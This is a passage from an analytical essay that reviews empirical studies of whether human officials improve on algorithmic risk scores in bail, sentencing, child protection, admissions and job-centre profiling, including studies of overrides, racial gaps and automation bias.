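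By this measure, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. The same was true within the race and sex subgroups examined.

Having a judge decide, instead of following the score automatically, made much more difference than showing the judge the score. In the cases where the judge didn't see the score's recommendation, the judge set cash bail for 25% of defendants, while always following the recommendation would have meant cash bail for about 36%. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the errors the score would have made alone, but the range was narrow enough to show that the score would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge did. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model that newer systems have long overtaken, and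 it was also harsher than the judge.

Some of that harshness may come from the formula and not from poor prediction, since a county that tolerated more risk could set the formula to recommend release more often. The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the score if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Many people would put the figure for violent crime well below that, where the data don't show clearly which did better. The score didn't clearly beat the judge at any weighting the researchers tried.

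The researchers also looked for cases where showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found would show it only for defendants who had a warning flag for violence and fairly high scores on the other two risks, and it would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point. Courts could reasonably ask whether that gain justifies running the tool for everyone.

This trial involved only one judge, and the analysis used interim data from roughly 40% of the enrolled cases. Another judge might have relied on the recommendation or ignored it completely. The trial is good evidence that giving a judge a score in hundreds of hearings can change very little, but it doesn't show how common that is.

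### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores, but the public safety gains that the designers had expected did not appear.

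An average can hide effects of this kind. If a score adds six months to one person's sentence and takes six months off another's, the average sentence is unchanged. So a score can change individual outcomes even when researchers find no overall effect.

Judges also changed the policy in practice by being lenient towards young defendants, whose scores were high, and by using the scores less over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that defendants who were married or employed also tended to receive more lenient departures from the advice, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. In a simulation, following the advice every time would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, an assumption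 the New York bail researchers took care to avoid.

If the simulation is roughly right, human review in Virginia undid part of what the legislature wanted. Judges may still have been deliberately lenient towards young offenders, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and also think he is less to blame.

Older studies seem to show larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of courts and agencies that had adopted risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the result as a small reduction in imprisonment, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If courts without a tool imprison 40 of every 100 people, that ratio means courts with one imprison about 30, which would be a large effect if it were real. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, equivalent to a fall from 30 in 100 to about 27.

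But more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. Studies of this kind typically compare the periods before and after a tool is introduced. A county that buys a risk tool is often trying to reduce its jail population at the same time, with new guidelines or a new chief judge, so the difference between the two periods includes the effects of those changes as well as any effect of the tool. I would put much more weight on the Wisconsin trial, although it is small.

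Laboratory experiments, mostly with members of the public, also suggest that an algorithm's advice has limited influence on people's predictions. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm.

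### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging result comes from a child protection agency in Colorado. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator, and sends one for around 30% of children. The agency uses a score from 1 to 20 to predict whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The score is based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not reflect the new allegation.

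In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial that randomly assigned the households for which teams could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, so they did not depend on the agency's own judgement of which children were in danger.

Children whose teams had the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, and did slightly better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Yet those teams did not investigate more children, and the chance of an investigation barely varied with a child's score, with or without the tool. An auditor who checked whether staff followed the algorithm would therefore have concluded that it had no effect.

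Grimon and Mills think the score helped, even though nobody followed it, because it saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The notes from the meetings give this some support. When teams had the score, they were somewhat more likely to mention custody or other children in the home, and to use words that distinguish past from present events. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted more than 15 minutes. However, the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number, high or low, would have reminded the teams to think about the family's past.

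Other results suggest that teams with the score were better at choosing which children to investigate and which could safely be left alone. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with the score came to less harm afterwards. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6% in the group without the score.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline. The fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068), and the result for the overall index narrowly meets it (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. The clearest effect was that the tool seems to have kept about 20 children out of the 1% with the worst hospital records, but they had not planned that test in advance. They detected no change in repeat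 reports about the children or in removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals. The tool's lead designer also runs the wider research programme that includes the trial. A second trial with the same result would make me much more confident.

Without the score, teams in the trial were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. This gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. The size of the change is very uncertain because only 170 of the children were Black, but Rittenhouse also reports smaller racial disparities after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool.

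### Would the score have done better alone?

State law prevented the Colorado agency from using the score alone to decide whether to investigate. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a long history does not justify one if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

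The analysis used the children whose teams had no score. Where the team's decision matched the score, the outcome was already known. Where the team investigated a child but following the score would have meant no investigation, the analysis assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the score. Where the team did not investigate but following the score would have meant an investigation, the analysis reduced the harm the child had suffered by an assumed benefit, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

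Even with these generous assumptions, the teams that saw the score did slightly better than the score alone unless an investigation did an implausibly large amount of good, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. According to the paper's summary, humans and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is a little stronger than this result supports. It seems safer to conclude that removing the social workers would not clearly have made children safer and would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families.

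A milder proposal would leave the teams in charge but require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. That would have made sense before the tool arrived, because the children with a score of 20 whom the teams left alone went on to suffer far more harm than average. Once the teams could see the score, the children with a 20 whom they still left alone came to only slightly more harm than the average child. The teams had found most of the endangered children without such a rule, so it would mainly have added visits to families who didn't need one.

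### What caseworkers said when they disagreed

Caseworkers in Douglas, another Colorado county, used a closely related tool, also scored from 1 to 20. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) recorded the caseworkers' meetings and analysed word-for-word transcripts of discussions about 207 reports, some of which the teams considered without a score. They found two decisions that changed because of a score.

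In one of these, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the question of whether the child's cuts were scratches, and persuaded the others to take the doubt seriously. In the other, the team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable enough to contact the colleagues handling that case. In both cases, a high score led people to look again at something they already knew, though neither team treated it as an answer.

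Most of the time the caseworkers looked for agreement between the score and their own view. When a low score followed a decision to close the file, they said it "makes sense" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's view. Scores near the middle frustrated people who had to answer yes or no, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen showed how likely removal was at each score, but nobody discussed those probabilities.

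When a score contradicted the team's judgement, the caseworkers explained it away. They said that the tool gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it left out things they knew, such as that the family already had a social worker. These objections were often reasonable. The tool did not use the current report, so a new injury or a recent divorce could not affect the score. But the caseworkers also guessed freely about how the tool worked, and some admitted that they had not read the training material. They could have found such an explanation for almost any score, but they looked for one only when they disagreed with it.

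Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. It makes human review look better than it is. If a team would have dismissed a contrary score, a score that agrees with the team adds nothing, even though the file appears to contain two opinions.

### Two counties, two results

Two similar tools apparently prevented injuries in one Colorado county but changed only two decisions in another. The same research centre helped to build both, and both use similar records to predict removal from home. The size of the trials may explain the difference. In the larger trial, the tool seems to have kept about 20 children out of the worst-harmed group, roughly one in every hundred children whose teams could see the score. A change that rare would hardly show up in 207 discussions, although it could still matter a great deal if it reached the right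 children.

The timing of the score may also have mattered. In Douglas County, caseworkers were supposed to discuss the report and reach an assessment before opening the score. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the team heard the allegation, looked at the score and then discussed the case. Seeing the score early can help a team decide what to ask, but once the team has reached an assessment, the score mostly serves as a check on it. Showing the score late therefore protects the team's independence but may make the score less useful. The effect of the order remains a guess, because nobody has randomised it in this setting.

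In a large county in the western United States, a software problem meant that a similar score could be displayed in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 records of children named in reports. They found no reliable change in the overall rate of investigation. In their summary, they report fewer investigations of low-risk families and more use of a less intrusive kind of assessment, though these effects were small and faded after the first months.

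These results are weaker than the sample size suggests. One passage of the paper attributes the overall effect to more investigations of low-risk families, the opposite of what the summary reports. The researchers also had no reliable record of which reports went to morning meetings before the tool was introduced, so they couldn't rule out that morning teams had always decided differently. The fading still matters because Virginia's judges also used their scores less over time. An agency that evaluates a tool in its first three months may be measuring a temporary effect of its novelty.

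National data are even harder to interpret. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), a study of 121 counties, finds that adopting risk tools for use during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by about 1% among the children investigated. The reduction was mostly among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national child protection records, finds that confirmed cases fall substantially after agencies adopt an algorithm. It argues that staff under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendations and shift from analysing cases to checking its outputs.

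The Douglas County recordings show the opposite. A fall in confirmed cases is weak evidence for that conclusion, because confirmations would also fall if staff became more careful about whom they accuse. But the recordings come from one county soon after its tool arrived, with researchers filming. People would probably be more likely to defer to a tool they had used for longer, when nobody was filming them.

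### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied a selective American university that showed admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Chance decided which model's score the officers saw. Both scores were defensible, so the study avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a misleadingly low score.

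If officers were deferring to the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. Their admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Applicants whose two scores were far apart showed no consistent pattern either.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, so one percentage point would increase such an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, and the study can't quite exclude an effect of that size. The study also had no group of applicants without scores, so it can't show whether the officers ignored the score altogether or used it while treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The second would be a sensible way to read an imprecise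 number, and it would mean that the score did affect their decisions.

### Do people trust machines too much?

The usual fear about human review is automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of it in court studies and think the evidence should calm lawyers' worries. Their conclusion seems right for American judges, but it doesn't follow for clerks in a benefits office.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. Participants in that experiment were also more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype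 about the group of the person it concerned, and this was equally true of advice from an algorithm and from a human expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had recently become a national scandal, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence can change with training or publicity, although this alertness could fade as officials forget the scandal.

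These experiments measure whether people trust a machine more than a person, so they would not detect someone who trusts both too readily. The participants also see only a few imaginary cases and have nothing at stake, while an official with 80 files and a weekly target has a practical reason to accept the system's output.

### Clerks who seldom disagree

The best-known example of officials with that reason comes from Poland's job centres. From 2014 a computer sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, using answers that a clerk had entered after an interview. The profile determined what help the person could receive, and people with the third profile could receive very little. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to official figures reported by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz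 in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

The evidence from the courts seems to contradict the evidence from the Polish clerks. The Wisconsin judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was available, while the clerks almost never did. Critics of human review tend to cite the clerks, and its defenders tend to cite the judges.

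The Wisconsin trial had a comparison group, which showed that the judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it. The Polish figure has no such baseline, because nobody recorded which profile a clerk would have chosen without the computer. The clerks might have agreed with nearly every result anyway, but I doubt it, because they had three profiles to choose from and the judge had only two options. Their near-perfect agreement is a reason to suspect that they deferred to the computer, but it doesn't measure how many people got the wrong help.

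### Why judges and clerks might differ

Status can't fully explain why officials disagree with a computer. Eiermann and colleagues point out that judges have better pay and more protection than most public servants, so they risk little by disagreeing. But the Douglas County caseworkers had no such protection, and they also disagreed with the score freely.

Independent information seems a more promising explanation. The judge had the hearing to draw on, the caseworkers had a new report that the tool did not use, and the admissions officers had essays and references, so each could name something the score had missed. The Polish clerk had interviewed the applicant, but mainly to answer the questions the computer required. A reviewer who knows little about a case beyond the model's inputs has little basis for disagreeing with its output. This would also explain why official review did so little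 for Deanna Amato, since the officers on her file relied on the same averaged figures.

The time spent on each case probably matters too. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes per report, with several people in the room. An official who processes thousands of files alone can't review each one that way, and Robodebt's budget depended on nobody doing so.

The effect of review may also depend on whether the reviewer has to act to change the result. A judge must decide every case, with or without a score, so departing from a recommendation takes no more effort than following it. The Polish clerk, by contrast, received a finished result that would stand unless someone changed it. Some agencies make disagreeing harder still, as the Dutch city with the Avola program may do. Reviewers are likely to agree often if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation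 and a conversation with a manager.

The form of the output may also affect whether human review changes outcomes. A risk score of 12 out of 20 leaves the decision open, as the Douglas County caseworkers complained, whereas a profile, a debt of A$2,924.28 or the word "ineligible" is already a decision, which the official can only let stand or reject.

These explanations fit the cases, but all of them were made after the results were known, and the features they rely on tend to occur together. Judges have status, independent information, time and a duty to decide, while clerks in mass administration often have none of these, so comparing the two groups can't show which feature matters. Lee and colleagues note that their experiment varied the score and not the institution around it, and the same is true of the trials in Wisconsin and Colorado. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from the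 United States, and from agencies willing to let researchers in.

Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms may therefore be right about clerks but too broad for courts. An agency could test how the output affects its own staff's decisions at little expense. In a random tenth of cases, it could hide the output until the official has written down a decision, then compare how often officials agree with the output when they have and haven't seen it. It could also randomly vary whether officials must explain a disagreement. If Polish job centres had done this for a few thousand interviews, we would know whether clerks agreed with the computer's output or had just stopped challenging it.

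## When officials depart from the score, are they right?

Overriding a score can make a decision better or worse. The override serves the individual only if it responds to something relevant that the score missed. A judge meets this condition if she releases a high-scoring defendant because he was in hospital when he missed his last court date. She does not meet it if she releases him because he reminds her of her nephew, even if he then attends every hearing.

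It is hard to tell from court records which of these happened. The judge may not record her reasons, or even know them. The outcome doesn't show which it was either, because a defendant with a 30% risk will probably behave well whatever the reason for his release. Researchers can therefore assess overrides only across many cases, and even then they have to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

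Most research on overrides tests only whether officials who depart from a score predict its target better than the score does. Predictive accuracy does not show whether an override was merciful or fair. If a judge releases a defendant because she is a sole carer, and she then misses a hearing, a study of missed hearings will still count the release as a mistake.

### Separating knowledge from leniency

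Suppose a judge would release 70 of 100 defendants if she followed a risk score, but she releases 80. She may agree with how the score ranks the defendants by risk and accept more risk, or she may think the ranking is wrong. Only a disagreement about the ranking tests whether she knows something that the score doesn't reflect.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate the two by asking what would have happened if the score had released the same number of people as the judge. For each judge they estimate:

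effect of discretion = M(judge) − M(score, at the judge's release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. The effect of discretion is zero for a judge who only wants a different threshold, because she releases the same people as the score would at her release rate. A positive effect means that her departures from the score's ranking made her decisions less accurate. If 14 of the 80 people she releases miss court or are arrested again, her M is 17.5%. If only 11 of the 80 people with the lowest scores would have done so, the score's M is 13.75%, and the effect of her discretion is 3.75 percentage points.

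The figure of 11 is the hard one to find, because she jailed some of those 80 people. Like the New York researchers, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Among defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff, one judge might release 85% of those she sees and another 95%. Plotting each judge's misconduct rate against the share released, and extending the line through the points to 100%, gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives the misconduct rate that following the score would have produced at each judge's release rate.

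The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw the score and a recommendation, and overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Compared with following the score at the same release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the remaining 10% did better. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release.

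The averages show that the detentions were poorly targeted. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13 people, got into trouble. If the judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7%, or about 15 people, would have done so. Keeping 17 people in jail therefore prevented trouble from only one or two of them. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points, but even at the top of that range, roughly four in five of the people in jail would have caused no trouble.

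Ten per cent of 62 judges is only six people, and the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share of judges who beat the score could be anywhere from near zero to just over a fifth. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to reliably identify those who beat the score. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so luck doesn't explain all of the differences between them.

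The score in this city was a simple points system. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with the kind of model used in the New York bail study, the share of judges who did worse rose to about 95%.

### What the better judges noticed

These judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked nothing. The judges' extra information came mostly from parts of the report that were not used in the score, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and a pretrial officer's notes about danger or mental illness. The study therefore tests how well judges read a file, and provides much less evidence about what an official might learn by listening to someone, which is what defenders of human judgement usually have in mind.

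To compare better and worse judges, the researchers had to use a low threshold for skill. Their "high-skill" group includes every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the score, so some of its members probably don't beat it.

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the score about equally often and treated the facts that went into it in much the same way. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The high-skill judges seem to have used unrecorded facts (U) well, while the low-skill judges mostly added noise (ε).

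Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict trouble. After a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but experience, political party and legal training made no clear difference.

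In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the low-skill group said they gave more weight to race. This offers some support for individual justice, because the judges who predicted best said they considered the person's circumstances.

Better prediction may be only part of the reason high-skill judges succeeded. They set cash bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, these judges also changed outcomes, which a score that only sorts people into "release" and "detain" could not have done.

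Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the information that the better judges used. A court could fairly easily add a note about addiction, for example. Each addition would leave judges with fewer good reasons to override the algorithm, and the remaining reasons would be unusual ones.

### Whether the other judges had other aims

The law in this city told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so by that standard a merciful release that leads to misconduct is an error. The researchers checked whether the low-skill judges were pursuing other goals. They repeated the analysis for violent crime alone and for different races, ages and levels of education, and in every group of defendants at least 74% of judges did worse than the score. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than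 the score did. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones don't seem to have traded accuracy for racial fairness.

As in New York, such checks can miss aims that the data don't record. Angelova and colleagues say their method does not suit sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once.

Officials can also agree with a score for reasons unrelated to the defendant. In a later study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

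Hiring offers a comparison outside the courts, with managers who can meet the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test, but according to Angelova and colleagues' summary, those who most often did so ended up with worse hires. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their exceptions should have improved the results. The study measured a worker's quality by how long they stayed, which is close to what an employer wants from such a test.

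### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Unlike these studies, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examined officials' reasons case by case, for a sample of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing with a prosecutor and a public defender, magistrates there decide whether someone charged with one of the more serious misdemeanours can go free on a promise to return, called a personal bond, or must put up money. The researchers used 22,361 such cases, decided by 21 magistrates.

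The researchers wanted to know how far a simple rule could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a rule of this kind. It consists of a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant, that leads to an answer. For each magistrate, the researchers generated all the small trees that matched past decisions nearly as well as the best one. They classed a decision as unexplainable if none of these trees reproduced it.

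About 18% of decisions were unexplainable, ranging from 2% for one magistrate to 33% for another. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and traced every one to an error in the data, records from outside the county, or case details missing from the database. On one form, someone had ticked two incompatible kinds of bond. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In two other cases, the database described family assaults in the same terms, but one man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate granted a personal bond only to the first man.

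The researchers then removed the unexplainable cases, which no tree could fit. A tree with at most five levels of questions reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But removing those cases was bound to improve the fit, and since the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, a rule that always refused would also have matched most decisions. Some trees still predicted both outcomes well. The best one for a magistrate labelled Judge 4 was about 93% accurate when grants and refusals counted equally.

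The trees differed greatly between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21, but whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most important facts for only 12. Two magistrates' trees gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed in only about 55% of cases.

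The study treats 55% agreement as close to guessing, but the right comparison is less clear, because two people who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time. Agreement as low as 55% suggests that some magistrates refused far more often than others, or that the matched cases were not typical. In either case, a defendant's chances depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case.

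This gives supporters of rules a good argument. If a few recorded facts account for most decisions, officials are already deciding most defendants' cases by a formula, but one that is unpublished and varies with who is on duty.

The unexplainable cases support the view that officials are sometimes right to depart from the score. Most of the examples do not reflect mood or irrelevant cues, although the study calls them noise. The man who missed his court date was in custody elsewhere, which was probably the most important fact about his absence. A binding score would have counted the absence against him and treated the two assaults as the same. About 4,000 decisions in the full data fitted no good tree, so even a small share of genuine exceptions would affect many people.

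The study does not report how many of the 100 cases fell into each category, so the size of that share is unknown. A wrongly ticked box is a clerical error and is not evidence about judgement. The researchers also had no data on what defendants did after release, so they could not tell whether the magistrates' exceptions, or their habits, were sound. Their findings would fit a mixed system quite well, in which one published rule covers ordinary cases and magistrates must write down the unrecorded fact that justifies each departure. The researchers do not recommend either rules or discretion over the other.

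### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether staff notice when a score is wrong. Since August 2016, the staff who screen calls about possible abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20. For more than a year, some of the database queries behind it wrongly returned zeros, so the score shown was sometimes too low or too high, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

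Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because in that range investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. For children who should have had the very highest scores, staff were about as likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

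Staff were much worse at catching scores that were too high, so human review gave little protection to parents whose scores were wrongly high. The tool marked the families it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, which staff could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all marked families and 57% of those marked by mistake.

This may depend partly on which mistake officials fear. A screener who dismisses a call about a child who later dies will have to answer for it, while few people hear about a needless visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland that found the opposite pattern. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too high because of a clerical error, but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences. If this explanation is right, an agency can't assume its reviewers will catch errors in both directions.

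The comparison also uses the correct score as the standard, so it mostly measures whether staff could recognise scores that a technical fault had made wrong. They could because they still had the county's original records, which showed the true figures where the tool had zeros. They were correcting recorded facts, the X of the notation, and the study doesn't show how well they used facts that aren't in any database. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is a practical version of the worry that officials lose judgement they no longer exercise.

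### Overrides and racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, used the same county's records to ask what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran everything again:

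| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Part of the difference arises because following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children in both groups. But the relative gap was also smaller under the staff's decisions. Staff sent investigators to Black children 16% more often than to white children, compared with 36% more often if they had followed the tool alone.

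Staff said they looked at the whole situation and gave less weight to old records. A post by GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, has the same title as the first paper and describes a worker who thought a ten-year-old prison sentence "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This is a plausible example of the score missing something relevant, since a conviction can keep raising a score long after it has stopped affecting the child.

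A smaller gap between the groups doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because the groups might have faced different dangers. The accuracy figures don't show which decisions were better either. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With corrected data the order reversed, to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the staff, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They add that staff were not trying to predict the same thing as the tool, so it was unfair to judge them on its target. The reversal is a good reason to distrust confident claims about accuracy in this field, including those of the tool's supporters.

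Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), point out that the tool was not designed to run alone, and call the earlier exercise purely theoretical. They instead compared decisions staff made with the tool with those made before it arrived. Calls about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about white children, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the racial gap in removals from home within three months. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to design the tool, so they have an interest in the result.

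Both findings can be true, because the staff may have reduced the tool's racial gap while the tool reduced the staff's own. But the findings suggest different policies. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the staff's freedom to disagree with the tool, whereas the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found came mainly from the highest-risk calls, where the default was to investigate and staff had the least freedom.

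Elsewhere, as with the Virginia sentences, overrides have widened racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Human discretion does not inherently favour the disadvantaged. In Allegheny County, staff had the original records and some time to read them, which may matter more than their good intentions.

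### When the model is the stronger partner

The widest evidence on combining people with machines comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), a review that pooled 106 experiments, most of them outside government. On average, a person working with an AI system did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to worsen results when the task was to choose between fixed options and to improve results on creative tasks.

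Results also depended on whether people or the AI system did better alone. In an experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. The bird experts were apparently better than the readers of hotel reviews at judging when to ignore the system.

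Officials find it harder to improve on a model by overriding it as the model gets more accurate. In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. To avoid adding errors overall, at least half of an official's overrides must therefore fall on cases the model got wrong. If the model is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, she has to find its errors 1.7 times as often as she would by picking cases at random. If it is wrong in only 10, she has to find them five times as often.

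The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023, but a trial of GPT-4 by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) fits the same pattern as the hotel reviews. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a person with the same written information would probably find it even harder to improve on them.

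The child protection trial in Colorado looks more like the example of the birds. Grimon and Mills note that their result agrees with the review, because the social workers understood what went into the score and had information that it didn't include, above all the new allegation. They had that advantage partly because the older tool couldn't use the allegation. A language model could read it too, so the team would need other information to justify departing from the model's advice. A social worker may get that information by telephoning the child's teacher, but is unlikely to get it just by rereading the same file.

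## What makes a human review more than a signature?

A signature on a form may not show whether a social worker phoned the child's teacher or only reread the file. Lawmakers have to distinguish between these kinds of review, because many of a person's rights depend on whether a human really made the decision. So far they have specified in some detail who the reviewer must be, but in much less detail how the reviewer must work.

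### When a score counts as the decision

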